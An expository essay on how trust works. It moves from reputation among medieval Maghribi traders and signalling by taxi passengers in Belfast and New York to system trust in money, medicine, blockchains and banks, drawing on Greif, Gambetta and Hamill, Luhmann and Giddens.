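Edwards and Ogilvie object that many lawsuits may be missing from the Geniza, because the rules for depositing papers there applied to those in Hebrew characters, while Muslim courts kept records in Arabic script. Greif responds that many papers in Arabic script survive there anyway, and some show Maghribis using Muslim courts for other business. The Maghribis' letters are also full of commercial news, and one would expect lawsuits against agents to appear in them.

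The counts support Greif less than they seem to because, as he points out, lawsuits would be rare if courts were useless but also if fear of the courts kept agents honest. Shunning could be rare for the same reasons, so counting punishments cannot settle the dispute. What the courts could do is better evidence. The Jewish court could not check an agent's report independently, awarded no damages, and charged no interest on late payments. It also had trouble finding people who moved away. In a case from 1085, a merchant appointed someone to sue a former partner who had been avoiding him for about ten years. Such a court could put pressure on a dishonest agent, but it probably did little to deter him.

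The two sides also disagree about how closed the group was. Edwards and Ogilvie stress that Maghribis entered business associations with outsiders. Greif says he never claimed otherwise. He counts between six and ten Muslims among at least 550 partners and agents, or less than 2 percent. His theory predicts a low figure, because an outsider who can't expect more work from the group has less to lose by cheating. But shared language, religion and family could also explain the low figure, so this may have been what Zucker calls characteristic-based trust.

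The Maghribis' trust seems to have followed personal connections, not religion alone. They thought trade with Christian Europe highly profitable, yet they did not use Italian Jews as agents. After some of them married into Jewish trading families in Egypt, they moved more of their trade to the Syrian coast, where those families already did business. This fits Greif's theory, but it also fits Edwards and Ogilvie's picture of a network without a clear boundary.

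The letters therefore settle less than either side claims. They show that news of misconduct travelled, that merchants punished people who had not harmed them, and that some traders also went to court. We cannot tell from them what proportion of agents stayed honest because they feared being shunned, since merchants did not write letters explaining why they had not stolen. The evidence for punishment by third parties is good, though it rests on a handful of cases. The evidence for a coalition with definite members is much weaker, and Greif's 2012 defence does not depend on one.

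### The Genoese alternative

Greif compared the Maghribis with the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa, who faced the same problem with agents. Genoese merchants relied more on courts and on each merchant's own dealings with his agent. They recorded agency contracts before notaries, and wives co-signed some loans so that the wives' property could serve as security. Between 1155 and 1164, people from outside Genoa sent or carried at least 18 percent of the total that went abroad through agents.

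In thirteenth-century Italy, families also began to pool their capital permanently and employ agents from outside the family long-term. The repeated-dealing condition shows why this helps. If a permanent post raises *d* from 0.8 to 0.9, a single employer's future business is worth 90 to the agent, more than the 60 he could steal. The employer then no longer needs other merchants to shun an agent who cheats.

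Granovetter's claim fits the Maghribis better than the Genoese, who seem to have relied much more on contracts. The comparison is imperfect because the Genoese left thousands of notarial records while the Maghribis mostly left letters, so each archive is biased towards the method that the group wrote down. Greif's evidence that Genoese merchants did not publicise each other's misconduct also comes partly from a sixteenth-century family archive, some five hundred years later than the Maghribi letters.

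Greif traces the difference partly to culture. He argues that Jewish and Muslim teaching made members of a community responsible for each other, while Christian teaching in Genoa centred on the individual. Edwards and Ogilvie find no evidence that the Maghribis had more collectivist beliefs than Europeans. Greif's suggestion is plausible, but with only two groups to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of religion from that of better courts.

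### When reputation stops working

Shunning deters a cheat only if he cannot easily find work elsewhere. Suppose that after losing the two merchants, the agent could find outside customers whose trade is worth 30 to him. His loss from being shunned then falls from 80 to 50, so he gains by stealing 60. The same happens if he can come back under another name. A group therefore needs a boundary, though it may be a loose one. Jean Ensminger's study in Cook's volume describes nomadic herders on the Kenyan coast near Somalia who dealt with their own agency problem by treating people outside the family as kin, which gave those outsiders a place in the group that they could lose.

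News must also reach the people meant to act on it. If the second merchant has only an even chance of hearing about a theft, the agent's expected loss is 40 + 20 = 60, which is just enough to keep him honest. If the chance is any lower, he cheats. The Maghribis put a good deal of effort into spreading news, and about 15 percent of the content of their letters is about how other traders behaved. Strangers who trade online now often get such information from reputation scores.

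Sometimes an organisation has to collect information about who can be trusted itself. Cook describes Carol Heimer's study of "Jane", a network that helped American women find abortions when these were illegal. The women could not easily take a careless doctor to court, and many unqualified people offered the same service. Members of Jane therefore asked each woman after her abortion how competent and trustworthy the doctor had been. This allowed women who would never meet to benefit from each other's experience.

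Finally, the relationship must not be about to end. If two merchants each have one more deal to offer, the agent has only 16 to lose. A known final date is worse still, because the agent will cheat on the last deal and so no merchant will offer it. The deal before it then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies. Greif's model avoids this collapse by assuming that relationships end unpredictably, for example through bankruptcy or a change in trade routes.

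The Geniza contains one case of an agent who lost interest in trade. A Maghribi merchant named Abraham ben Saadya sent his brother and his son to Fustat with a large quantity of goods. The brother became the pupil of an alchemist, who ran up a large debt and fled. The authorities suspected the brother of helping him escape and confiscated the goods. They failed to catch the brother, but they seized Abraham's son and another relative, who died after torture. The brother later recovered the goods with a bribe but kept them, and Abraham had to ask the Jewish court to help him get them back. Greif argues that the brother saw his future in alchemy, where it hardly mattered what merchants thought of him.

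## Taxi drivers in Belfast and New York: trust from visible characteristics

A Maghribi merchant could wait for letters before choosing an agent, but a taxi driver hailed at night has a few seconds to decide about a stranger he will probably never meet again. He has to judge the person by appearance and behavior. Sometimes he relies on the stranger's similarity to himself, as in what Zucker called characteristic-based trust, but he may also consider age, clothes or manner.

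*Streetwise* (2005), by Diego Gambetta and Heather Hamill, describes how taxi drivers in Belfast and New York made these decisions. Both cities were dangerous for drivers. According to a 1996 federal estimate, taxi drivers in the United States were sixty times more likely to be murdered at work than the average worker. A study of 280 killings of drivers in the United States and Canada found that the attacker was a passenger inside the car in three quarters of the cases.

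### The drivers and their dangers

In Belfast, drivers mainly feared sectarian attacks. Since 1972 attackers had killed seventeen of the city's taxi drivers, most of them Catholics. Protestant drivers were also at risk from feuds between Loyalist paramilitary groups, and in December 2000 one of them, Trevor Kell, was lured by a bogus call and killed. In New York the main danger was robbery. At least 250 drivers of livery cabs, which customers usually order by phone from a local office, were murdered there between 1990 and May 2002.

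The Belfast fieldwork took twenty weeks in the spring and summer of 2001. The researchers interviewed 45 drivers and dispatchers, 19 of them Catholic and 26 Protestant, rode with five drivers as they worked, and sat in the dispatch offices of five firms. They also talked to 40 ordinary passengers, ten harmless passengers who looked threatening, ten people who had run off without paying and three who had robbed drivers. They recruited some drivers by posing as ordinary customers, phoning for a taxi and explaining themselves during the ride.

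The research was harder in New York, where it began in the autumn of 2001, soon after the terrorist attacks. Some drivers wondered whether the researchers worked for the government or a newspaper. The researchers interviewed 63 drivers, but of their 45 interviews with Hispanic drivers, only 32 were good enough to analyse. They did not manage to interview anyone in either city who had been arrested for a serious attack on a driver, so their account of the most dangerous impostors comes mostly from drivers and newspapers.

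### Signs of things that nobody can see

Gambetta had worked out the theory behind the study with Michael Bacharach in "Trust in Signs" (2001), a chapter in the volume that Cook edited. They use the term "trust-warranting property" for anything that would lead a person to honour trust in a particular matter. Honesty is one example, but the property need not be a virtue. A driver can also trust a passenger who is too frail to attack anyone or too rich to need the money from a robbery.

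A driver cannot see honesty or wealth, so he may rely on visible signs of them, such as a steady look or a good coat. He then has to ask whether the sign is genuine, which Bacharach and Gambetta call the secondary problem of trust. A wicked uncle, for example, may smile in order to seem kind. A mimic, in their terms, is someone who deliberately displays a sign of a property he lacks. A mimic may also hide a bad sign, for instance by wearing long sleeves over a tattoo.

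People face this problem even with people they know. Coleman retells a story about a Norwegian ship owner who phoned a London bank and asked for £200,000 within half an hour. The manager arranged the payment immediately. A trainee who was listening asked how the manager could be sure who was calling, since voices are easy to imitate. Coleman did not pursue the question, but it applies to all process-based trust, because a record of honest dealing helps only if the trustor can tell that they are dealing with the person who earned it.

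### What makes a sign reliable

A sign perfectly separates safe passengers from dangerous ones when a safe passenger gains more from being trusted than he loses by producing the sign, and an impostor would gain less than he lost.

Suppose a ride home is worth $20 to a safe passenger, while a robber expects to take $200. Both will smile, since smiling is free, and both can afford a few dollars for a respectable newspaper. Now suppose the driver accepts only people who phone from home and give their address. An honest caller loses almost nothing by doing this, but a robber would be telling the police where to find him. If he would pay $1,000 to avoid that, he will not call.

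A phone booking could deter most robbers but fail to protect drivers from the kind of bogus call that led to Kell's death. A gunman may value his target at far more than $1,000, or he may be able to call from an address that has nothing to do with him.

A sign is reliable if faking it would be more trouble for an impostor than the gain is worth, even if honest people display it effortlessly. A middle-aged woman, for example, shows her age and sex without trying, but a young man would find both very hard to imitate.

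People can also differ in how much they value future dealings, and this can determine whether they gain more from honesty or cheating, as with the Maghribi agents. Przepiorka and Diekmann's model in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness* shows how a costly signal can reveal this difference. Suppose each honest deal brings 10 and cheating once brings 30. Honest dealing is then worth 50 to a trustee with a discount factor of 0.8, but only 20 to one with a discount factor of 0.5, who will cheat. A gift that costs 40 would reveal which trustee is which, because only the patient one would gain by giving it in return for being trusted.

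Przepiorka and Diekmann tested the model in laboratories in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland. Contrary to their main hypothesis, letting trustees send costly signals did not raise overall trust, and under some conditions lowered it. They think this happened because many trustees who stood to gain by cheating were honest anyway. If most strangers would behave well without proof, asking for proof may only make people wary of those who do not supply it.

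### How impostors spoil a sign

How much a driver learns from a sign depends on how many safe and dangerous people display it. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 passengers are dangerous, and that 95 percent of safe passengers and 20 percent of dangerous ones display a certain sign. (The rate of 1 in 100 is only for illustration. A New York driver could meet twenty to twenty-five new people a day, so at this rate he would meet a dangerous one every four or five working days.)

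| | Safe | Dangerous | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 9,405 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Sign absent | 495 | 80 | 13.9% |

A driver who accepts only people with the sign cuts his risk from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent, but he turns away 575 people, 495 of them harmless.

If impostors learn about the sign and 95 percent of them display it, the driver accepts 9,405 safe passengers and 95 dangerous ones. His risk is back at 1 percent, so the sign no longer lowers it. If he keeps using the sign, he still turns away the same 495 harmless people but now avoids only five dangerous ones.

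Drivers can look more closely at passengers before this happens. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) presents a game in which the amount of mimicry and the effort people put into detecting it depend on each other. In a simplified version, suppose a careful check costs a driver $1 worth of time and catches 80 percent of impostors, and an attack would cost him $1,000. Checking pays if the share of impostors, multiplied by 0.8 and by $1,000, is more than $1, which means more than 1 impostor in 800 passengers.

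If impostors are more common than 1 in 800, every driver checks and most impostors give up. If they are rarer, drivers stop checking and impostors return, so their share tends towards 1 in 800. This figure does not depend on how much an impostor can steal. If robbery becomes more profitable, drivers have to check more often to deter it, but the share of impostors at which a check is worth a driver's time stays the same. If an attack would cost the driver $10,000, the figure falls to 1 in 8,000.

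*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* draws the same conclusion, that the rate of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics. Mimicry may be quite rare even when the stakes are as high as in a genocide, if detection is moderately accurate. This assumes that the prospect of being caught can deter an impostor, so it would not apply to a gunman who is willing to go to prison. It also does not describe the period when drivers are still learning about a new trick, during which some of them may die.

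### What the drivers looked for

Drivers in the two cities shared many preferences. *Entry Points*, James Bowman's review for The Times Literary Supplement, lists twelve that Gambetta and Hamill found. Drivers preferred older passengers to younger ones, women to men, white people to black people, and people who looked wealthy to people who looked poor. They would rather take one passenger than several, and someone who had phoned than someone in the street. They liked passengers who were calm, open and absorbed in their own affairs, and were wary of those who asked many questions.

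Hispanic drivers in New York also preferred Hispanic passengers, and Belfast drivers preferred passengers of their own religion. But Catholics and Protestants in Belfast mostly look alike, though some people there falsely believed that Catholics have closer-set eyes. A passenger's destination was a better clue to their religion, because many pubs and clubs drew their customers from one side only. Drivers also asked questions that an impostor would struggle to answer, such as ones requiring local knowledge.

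Some signs made sense only in their setting. In his *Book review* (2006), Möllering highlights the surprising finding that Belfast drivers were suspicious of sober passengers on a Saturday night. Drivers generally preferred women, but teenage girls were among the passengers New York drivers dreaded most. Drivers seldom relied on a single sign. A cluster of signs is harder to fake because an impostor has to get all of them right.

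Gambetta and Hamill conclude that drivers reason much as the theory predicts, paying most attention to signs that are hard to fake. Drivers often described their judgements as "gut feelings", but the researchers think these feelings follow a logic. The interviews make it plausible that drivers think about impostors, but they are weaker evidence that drivers consider how hard each sign is to fake, because the researchers could not vary one sign while holding everything else constant.

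The researchers considered showing drivers photographs of possible passengers, but expected the drivers to ask what time it was, where the person was standing and whether there was a football match that night. They also considered a laboratory game with money, but it would have left out the local knowledge they wanted to study.

An older study, which Möllering criticises Gambetta and Hamill for overlooking, supports part of their account. James Henslin became a cab driver in St. Louis and reported in 1968 that drivers there judged passengers by sex, age, ethnicity, neighbourhood and sobriety. He did not use signalling theory, so he was not looking for evidence to support it. His findings suggest that drivers use such signs, but not that the signs reliably identify trustworthy passengers.

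Möllering also thinks signalling theory leaves out trust itself. Even a cluster of good signs leaves some risk, and Gambetta and Hamill report that drivers had to "shut off" certain dangers and try not to think about them. For Möllering, a driver manages risk by reading signs, and begins to trust when he accepts the risk that remains. This is the leap that Lewis and Weigert described. Yet a driver who thinks the remaining risk is small enough to be worth a fare would behave the same way. Möllering's view fits somewhat better with drivers trying not to think about danger, since someone comfortable with the odds would not need to.

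### Why likeness might produce trust

A Catholic driver in Belfast had reason to prefer a Catholic passenger, because he feared Loyalist gunmen and a Catholic was very unlikely to be one. Shared religion made one particular motive for killing him improbable, so he did not have to think Catholics more honest than Protestants or expect special kindness from them.

This explanation does not cover a farmer who prefers a storekeeper of her own church. She may trust him because they have the same expectations about a fair deal, because their church could punish him if he cheated her, or simply because she favours her own kind. The psychologist Marilynn Brewer called this kind of trust "depersonalized trust", because it rests on a category and not on knowledge of the person. Some experiments help distinguish these explanations.

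Margaret Foddy, Michael Platow and Toshio Yamagishi (2009), in "Group-Based Trust in Strangers", had students choose which of two strangers, one from their own group and one from another, would divide a sum of money with them. Students tended to choose the stranger from their own group, even when they held a less favourable stereotype of that group than of the other. The preference disappeared when students believed that the stranger would not know their group.

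If the students had merely liked their own group, or thought its members were nicer people, what the stranger knew should not have mattered. They seem to have expected members of their group to treat a fellow member well. Fear of punishment is unlikely to explain this, since the strangers divided the money only once and could not easily suffer for being mean. The students may instead have thought that others would favour their own group. The experiment is evidence against in-group liking as the trustor's reason, but it does not show what the trustor believes about the trustee's reasons.

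In "Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?" (2007), James Habyarimana, Macartan Humphreys and colleagues studied how people actually treated members of their own ethnic group, using games played by 300 people selected at random from a poor neighbourhood of Kampala, Uganda. In one game, players divided money with someone whose picture they could see. When the other person could not see them, players were no more generous to people of their own ethnic group than to others. When they knew that the other person could see who they were, some players who had been selfish in private gave more to members of their own group.

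This is evidence against a simple preference for one's own group, which should have appeared in private too. It suggests that people of the same group follow a norm of treating each other well, and that some follow it mainly when others can identify them. The study also found that people of the same ethnic group were more closely linked through social networks, so they could more easily track down someone who had cheated them. Shared expectations and the threat of punishment may therefore support each other.

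In both experiments, belonging to the same group made much more difference when both sides could know they shared it than when only one could. Shared membership may therefore give a driver little reason to trust a passenger he recognises as a member of his own group if the passenger does not recognise him as one. However, neither experiment tested anything as dangerous as picking up a stranger at night, and a person who shares a few coins fairly may still rob a driver.

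### The passengers who walk home

When drivers use race or neighbourhood as a sign, most of the people they refuse are harmless. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 passengers from one group is dangerous and 5 in 1,000 from another. A driver who refuses everyone in the second group would be right that its members are five times as likely to be dangerous, but he would turn away 199 harmless people for every dangerous one.

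Gambetta and Hamill defend the drivers in what they call an ethical digression. According to The Times Literary Supplement, they quote the social theorist Jon Elster, who asks whether it would still be unfair to consider ethnic markers if drivers who ignored them were virtually certain to be killed at some point. They also observe that drivers usually need two or three bad signs before they refuse anyone, and lose money each time they do. On this view, a driver who takes race into account is no more guilty of racism than he is of ageism when he prefers older passengers.

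Few people would ask a driver to accept near-certain death, as in Elster's case, but we can infer little from it about cases where the difference in risk is small or other signs would serve as well. Requiring several bad signs doesn't remove the unfairness either. A driver who refuses anyone with three bad signs, and counts being black as one of them, will refuse a black passenger with two other bad signs but accept a white passenger with the same two. The comparison with age is also weak, because young people grow old and because black passengers may meet the same suspicion from shopkeepers, landlords and, more recently, hosts on rental platforms.

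Drivers may also be wrong about the risk. If they wrongly think a certain kind of passenger is dangerous, they have little chance to find out, because they never pick those passengers up, whereas they will eventually discover a mistake about passengers they trust. Colleagues who share the belief will not correct it either. This makes it hard to measure how accurate the drivers' judgements were, since nobody knows what the people they refused would have done.

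Harmless passengers whose appearance makes drivers suspicious have to offset it. The black American writer Lawrence Otis Graham waved a copy of the *Wall Street Journal* to make taxis stop, and black footballers in London sent white friends to hail cabs for them at night. Some of these tactics are easy enough for a robber to copy, so they cannot fully reassure a careful driver. They may still persuade him to stop, which gives the passenger a chance to offer better evidence. Passengers who cannot get a driver to stop may have to walk.

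Drivers sometimes had to hide signs of their identity too. Belfast taxi drivers wore badges that showed a photograph and a number but left out their name and address, either of which could have revealed their religion to someone who wanted to kill them.

Passengers can more easily tell whether a taxi is genuine where regulators provide a sign that is hard to fake. An impostor in New York would have to steal a yellow cab. Even then, his face would not match the photograph on display, and other drivers would soon be looking for the cab's number. London's minicabs were much easier to imitate, and the police reported that men posing as minicab drivers sexually assaulted 233 women there in 2001. Passengers carry no similar official sign, so drivers have to judge them by age, sex, race and manner.

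## Money, medicine and air travel: trust in impersonal systems

Sociologists use the term system trust for trust in the working of an impersonal system rather than in any person within it. A New York taxi driver may study a passenger's face, clothes and manner before he lets her in, but he barely looks at the $20 note she pays him with. He has never met anyone at the Federal Reserve, which issues the notes, and this one is useful to him only if other strangers will accept it. People show the same trust when they swallow a prescribed pill or board an aircraft.

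### Simmel on money

In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), Georg Simmel argued that people could not use money if they accepted only what they could prove or had observed. They must also trust each other and the government that issues it. Möllering quotes Simmel's view that the security people feel in owning money is perhaps the most concentrated form of "confidence in the socio-political organization and order". Simmel also noticed that money lets people live far from what they own. A landlord in Berlin can live off an estate he never visits, as long as the income reaches him in a form that Berlin shopkeepers accept.

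Simmel contrasted trust in money with what he called weak inductive knowledge, such as a farmer's belief that a field will bear grain because it did in previous years. He thought trust in money also included an almost religious faith, which he found hard to describe. He called it a state of mind "both less and more than knowledge".

The taxi driver may not need any such faith. Like the farmer, he can rely on experience, since he has spent thousands of notes without trouble. His evidence does seem weaker than the farmer's, because a note has value only if people expect others to accept it, and they could all change their minds in a week. A field's yield doesn't depend on what farmers expect. But the driver may simply not think about this difference, rather than making up for it with faith.

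In a chapter of Sasaki's *Trust in Contemporary Society* (2019), the sociologist Jack Barbalet argues that "confidence" would translate Simmel's meaning better than "trust". He points out that English writers around 1900 mostly used "trust" for ways of holding property or organising companies, but this is weak evidence about Simmel, who wrote in German. His better argument is that misplaced trust reflects on the person who trusted. If a friend lets me down, I have misjudged my friend, whereas if I expect a dry day and it rains, I have only been wrong about the weather. He thinks that people's attitude to money or government is closer to an expectation about the weather.

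Barbalet adds that trusting another person enables people to do things they would otherwise avoid, whereas confidence in a system moves them to act mainly when the system breaks down. Money seems to be a counterexample, since a driver would not take a stranger across the city for a banknote if he doubted its value. Barbalet also cites research that found at most a weak association between trust in other people and trust in political institutions. This is good evidence that the two attitudes differ, but it doesn't show that only one of them is trust, since someone's trust in her sister may also have little to do with her trust in her mechanic.

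Someone who keeps her savings in dollars trusts the system, as the sociologists define trust. Baier, whose test is stricter, would call this mere reliance, because a currency cannot betray her.

### Luhmann's first account

Niklas Luhmann started from the idea that trust reduces complexity, which Lewis and Weigert took from him. A taxi driver who accepts a banknote could worry that it is forged, that the government will fall or that shops will refuse it. By trusting, he acts as though only some of these futures were possible, and so he can keep working.

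In his early work, Luhmann distinguished system trust from the personal trust that people build step by step. In a passage Möllering quotes, he writes that a person who trusts money assumes that a system is working and "places his trust in that function, not in people". This trust grows each time the system works as expected. Nobody has to understand the whole system, because people can trust the experts who maintain its controls. Luhmann thought people also assume that everybody else trusts the system.

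This last assumption makes system trust fragile in a way that personal trust is not. A farmer can go on trusting a storekeeper she has dealt with for ten years even if her neighbours do not, but someone with excellent reasons to think a currency is sound will still lose her savings if everyone else abandons it.

### Familiarity, confidence and trust

Luhmann (2000) revised this account in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, an essay first published in 1988. He wrote that taking part in large systems such as the economy or politics "requires confidence, but not trust".

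Luhmann began with familiarity, the background that people take for granted. Someone who had never seen paper money would not know what the taxi passenger was offering and could hardly decide whether to trust it. Luhmann thought that people can develop confidence and trust only within a world already familiar to them.

Confidence is the ordinary attitude to things that could go wrong. People leave home without a weapon. They expect politicians to try to avoid war, and they don't expect a car to leave the road and hit them on a walk. They know such things happen, but they ignore the possibility because it is remote and because they would not know what else to do.

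Luhmann argued that trust requires a choice. Someone who buys a used car may get one with hidden faults, and parents who hire a babysitter may choose a bad one, but they could avoid the risk by giving up the car or the evening out. He added that the possible harm must be greater than the benefit, since otherwise people could simply calculate that the risk was worth taking. The traveller's lamp meets this condition because she risks $100 to gain $20.

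The difference shows in whom people blame when something goes wrong. A walker hit by a car blames the driver. Parents whose babysitter neglects their child will blame the babysitter but also regret hiring her. The distinction does not depend on how likely the harm is, and the parents may well have thought the babysitter less dangerous than the traffic.

Money involves both confidence and trust. A worker relies on confidence when she takes her wages in money, which she does without deciding to because she has no other practical way to take part in the economy. But she needs trust to save the money instead of spending it, or to choose one investment over another.

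Confidence turns into trust when people realize they have alternatives. Luhmann's example is an election, which lets citizens choose who governs them and so may turn their confidence in politicians into trust, "at least if your party wins". If they conclude that voting makes no difference, their trust reverts to confidence.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some Americans who had previously flown without much thought decided to drive instead. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 extra road deaths in the following year. Other researchers dispute how much of the rise in deaths came from people avoiding planes. If Gigerenzer is roughly right, people who moved from confidence to a conscious choice often chose the more dangerous option.

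Luhmann thought that losing confidence and losing trust have different effects. People without confidence in a system feel alienated but may keep using it because they have no alternative. People without trust stop doing particular things, such as seeing a doctor early or investing in a business. He wrote that wealthy Brazilians put their money into superfluous apartment buildings for each other rather than into industry. Such withdrawal may weaken the economy, which gives everyone less reason for confidence.

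Luhmann's distinction between confidence and trust is hard to study because it depends on how people see their situation. He accepted that the same visit to a doctor could be a matter of confidence in medicine, if the patient sees it as unavoidable, or of trust, if the patient sees it as a risky choice. A researcher who asks patients whether they considered going elsewhere may prompt them to consider it.

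In 1990 the British sociologist Anthony Giddens raised a different objection, that trust is usually a continuing state, not a series of conscious decisions. A passenger who has flown for twenty years may no longer think about crashes, but she still trusts pilots. Giddens also rejected Luhmann's claim that people who do nothing run no risk, since a patient who avoids doctors may die of a treatable illness. He therefore treated trust as a kind of confidence. His usage is closer to ordinary speech, but Luhmann's is better for explaining why someone may suddenly withdraw from a system that has not changed.

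### Giddens on abstract systems

Giddens used the term "abstract systems" for arrangements that let people depend on each other across great distances. Some are symbolic tokens, above all money, which people can exchange regardless of who they are. Others are expert systems, the technical knowledge behind houses, roads, medicine and aircraft. A man who climbs the stairs at home trusts the knowledge of an architect and a builder, although he could not check their calculations.

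Such systems allow people to do things that once took great skill. A passenger can fly from London to Los Angeles in about ten hours with only a vague idea of where Los Angeles is. Three or four centuries ago, the same journey required strength and expertise, and the traveler might well have died on the way. The modern passenger has to know what a ticket and an airport are, but her safety does not depend on knowing how to navigate.

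According to Giddens, trust in a person rests on faith in their honour or love, while trust in an abstract system, which he called a faceless commitment, rests on faith that the system's principles are correct. An airline passenger believes that engineers understand flight, but need not believe that they care about her.

Giddens offered two explanations of why people trust knowledge they do not have. The first is that school lessons present science as a body of settled facts, and pupils learn to respect experts long before they hear experts disagree. The second is that people have few alternatives. Someone who objects to fluoride can drink bottled water, but hardly anyone can give up piped water altogether. For this reason, Giddens described much system trust as a tacit acceptance of circumstances, often mixed with scepticism, which is close to what Luhmann meant by confidence.

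### Does a calm crew tell passengers anything?

Most people sometimes meet representatives of the systems they depend on, such as a doctor or an airline's cabin crew. Giddens called these meetings access points and thought they can strongly affect people's trust in medicine or aviation. Doctors therefore take care to appear solemn, and cabin crew to appear cheerful. Giddens suggested that the crew's casual manner reassures passengers as much as safety statistics do.

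Staff also keep much of their work out of sight. Giddens described this using the terms "frontstage" and "backstage", which he borrowed from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Experts need privacy partly to concentrate, but patients would also trust a hospital less if they saw every mistake its staff made. Luck also plays a larger part in expert work than experts like to show, even when nobody makes a mistake.

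If the staff hide their mistakes, however, meeting them may not give anyone a reason to trust the system. Under Bacharach and Gambetta's test for signs, a crew's conduct is evidence of safety only if the crew of an unsafe aircraft would behave differently. Usually they would not, because they know no more about a hidden crack in the engine than the passengers do.

Suppose that crews look calm on 99 percent of sound aircraft and on 95 percent of unsound ones. A passenger who sees a calm crew should lower her estimate of the danger by only about 4 percent, but if she sees a frightened crew, she should multiply it by five. This asymmetry would hold whenever nearly all crews look calm. Visible fear can therefore damage trust far more than composure can justify it. Giddens described access points as places where abstract systems are vulnerable.

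Outcomes at an access point can be better evidence of a system's reliability than the manner of the people who work there. A safe landing is some evidence that aviation is reliable, and a cure is some evidence that medicine is, although a patient often can't tell whether she would have recovered anyway. A bad experience may lead people to stop using a system. Giddens gives the example of an investor who loses money on a stockbroker's advice and moves to a savings account, though she would find it much harder to stop using money.

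### Something else to trust

A patient who trusts an unfamiliar surgeon because of a medical license must also trust the board that issued it, just as a farmer who accepts a banker's draft must trust the bank. Möllering therefore calls institutions both a basis and an object of trust.

Auditors and regulators support system trust, but they can't remove the need for it. The patient could look into the board's record, and then into whoever supervises the board. Luhmann was not much worried by this regress of checks, but Shapiro thought that people who respond to every doubt with another control would only become more dissatisfied.

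For Möllering, the patient's real choice is between accepting the assurance she has and demanding further safeguards. If she accepts it, she makes the same kind of leap he saw in the taxi drivers. He traces the idea of this leap to Simmel's passage on faith. He also draws on the American philosopher William James, who defended people's right to believe something without conclusive evidence if it is a real possibility for them. A patient who thinks surgeons are frauds therefore can't will herself to trust one.

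The idea that people rely on systems by making a leap past their doubts fits some cases better than others. A patient who worries about an operation but still signs the consent form may well make such a leap. A commuter who pays for coffee with a banknote doesn't seem to, because she has no doubts to set aside. Möllering acknowledges that Giddens saw commitment to abstract systems as often habitual and passive. In Luhmann's later terms, the patient trusts while the commuter has confidence, and the leap is mainly a feature of trust.

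### Blockchain as a confidence machine

Some software developers have tried to build money that requires no trust in anyone. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers share and update by fixed rules, so that no bank or official can alter it alone. The best-known blockchain underlies the digital currency Bitcoin. Supporters call such systems "trustless".

De Filippi, Mannan and colleagues (2022), in *Blockchain Technology, Trust & Confidence*, argue that a blockchain is a "confidence machine". Cryptography and financial incentives make users more confident that the network will carry out transactions as the rules require, and so reduce their need to trust each other. But people still write the rules and decide when to change them, so users have to trust software developers, the operators who validate transactions and various outside companies.

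An episode in 2016 showed how much can depend on those people. Someone exploited a flaw in the code of an investment fund on another blockchain, Ethereum, and took about $50 million worth of its currency. The network had carried out the code as written. Most participants then adopted new software that reversed the loss, while a minority kept using the old record. A user who had relied only on fixed rules would not have expected that other participants could override them.

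De Filippi and colleagues describe confidence as a lack of perceived risk, but Luhmann separated it from trust by whether people consider an alternative. By that criterion, someone who moves her savings from a bank into bitcoin is clearly trusting it, because she had a choice and will probably blame herself if the price collapses. "Confidence machine" therefore doesn't describe her decision to use bitcoin. It is a good name for what the software does, though, since once she owns bitcoin she may never wonder whether the network will record a payment. She can trust the currency as an investment and have confidence in how it works, just as Luhmann's worker has confidence in money as wages but needs trust to save it.

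### Trust in doctors and trust in medicine

Möllering, following Giddens, says that patients come to trust or distrust medicine largely through the doctors and nurses they meet. If these access points shape trust in the system, people who think well of their own doctors should also think well of medicine. Luhmann expected a looser connection, writing that people can have a good bank or a careful doctor and still view the wider system negatively. He mentioned many empirical studies in support but gave no figures.

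In a 2014 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Robert Blendon, John Benson and Joachim Hero reported that the share of Americans with great confidence in the leaders of the medical profession fell from 73 percent in 1966 to 34 percent in 2012. They also compared surveys from 29 countries. In the United States, 58 percent of adults agreed that the country's doctors could be trusted, which tied it with Croatia for 24th place. Yet the country ranked third for satisfaction with treatment at the last doctor's visit, with 56 percent completely or very satisfied.

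So a country's patients can be unusually satisfied with their care and unusually distrustful of doctors in general. This supports Luhmann, but satisfaction is not quite the same as trust. A patient may be happy with a quick appointment for a sore throat and still doubt that the doctor would put her interests before his income. A comparison of countries also can't show whether the satisfied patients and the distrustful ones are the same people.

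In 2002, Mark Hall and colleagues used a national survey of Americans and found that individuals who trusted their own doctor more also tended to trust doctors in general more. This is compatible with the comparison of countries. If every patient rates her own doctor a few points above the profession, the two averages will differ by the same amount, even though patients who rate their own doctor higher also rate the profession higher.

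The correlation supports Giddens only if experience with a doctor affects trust in medicine. It could also arise because people who already trust medicine judge their doctors more favourably, or because some people trust everybody more. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same patients from before they met a doctor until some time afterwards.

Recent changes suggest that access points are not the whole explanation. Roy Perlis and colleagues reported in 2024 that the share of American adults with a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5 percent in April 2020 to 40.1 percent in January 2024. Political arguments about the pandemic, which people mostly followed through the media, are a more plausible cause than doctors becoming so much worse at dealing with patients in less than four years. However, April 2020 was probably an unusual high point,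 when the public was praising hospital workers as heroes. The question also covered doctors and hospitals together, so we can't tell from it how far people's trust in their own doctors fell.

### When depositors run

Banks are a sharper test of trust, because depositors who lose it can withdraw their money. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained how a run can destroy even a sound bank. Suppose 100 people have each deposited $100 in a bank, which keeps $2,000 in cash and lends out the other $8,000. If it has to sell the loans quickly, it gets only 60 cents on the dollar.

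The bank can pay up to 20 depositors at once from its cash. If a twenty-first asks, it has to sell loans at a loss and can no longer fully repay everyone who waits. If all 100 depositors ask for their money, the bank can raise $6,800, so 68 get their $100 and the last 32 get nothing. A depositor who knows the loans are good should still join the queue if she expects the others to. This supports Luhmann's view that system trust includes an assumption about everyone else's trust.

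A bank run can end as quickly as it began. After a month of withdrawals in early 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt closed every American bank on 6 March. Congress passed an emergency banking law three days later, and on 12 March Roosevelt said on the radio that the banks that reopened would be safe. The economic historian William Silber found that within two weeks of the reopening, Americans had returned more than half of the cash they had hoarded.

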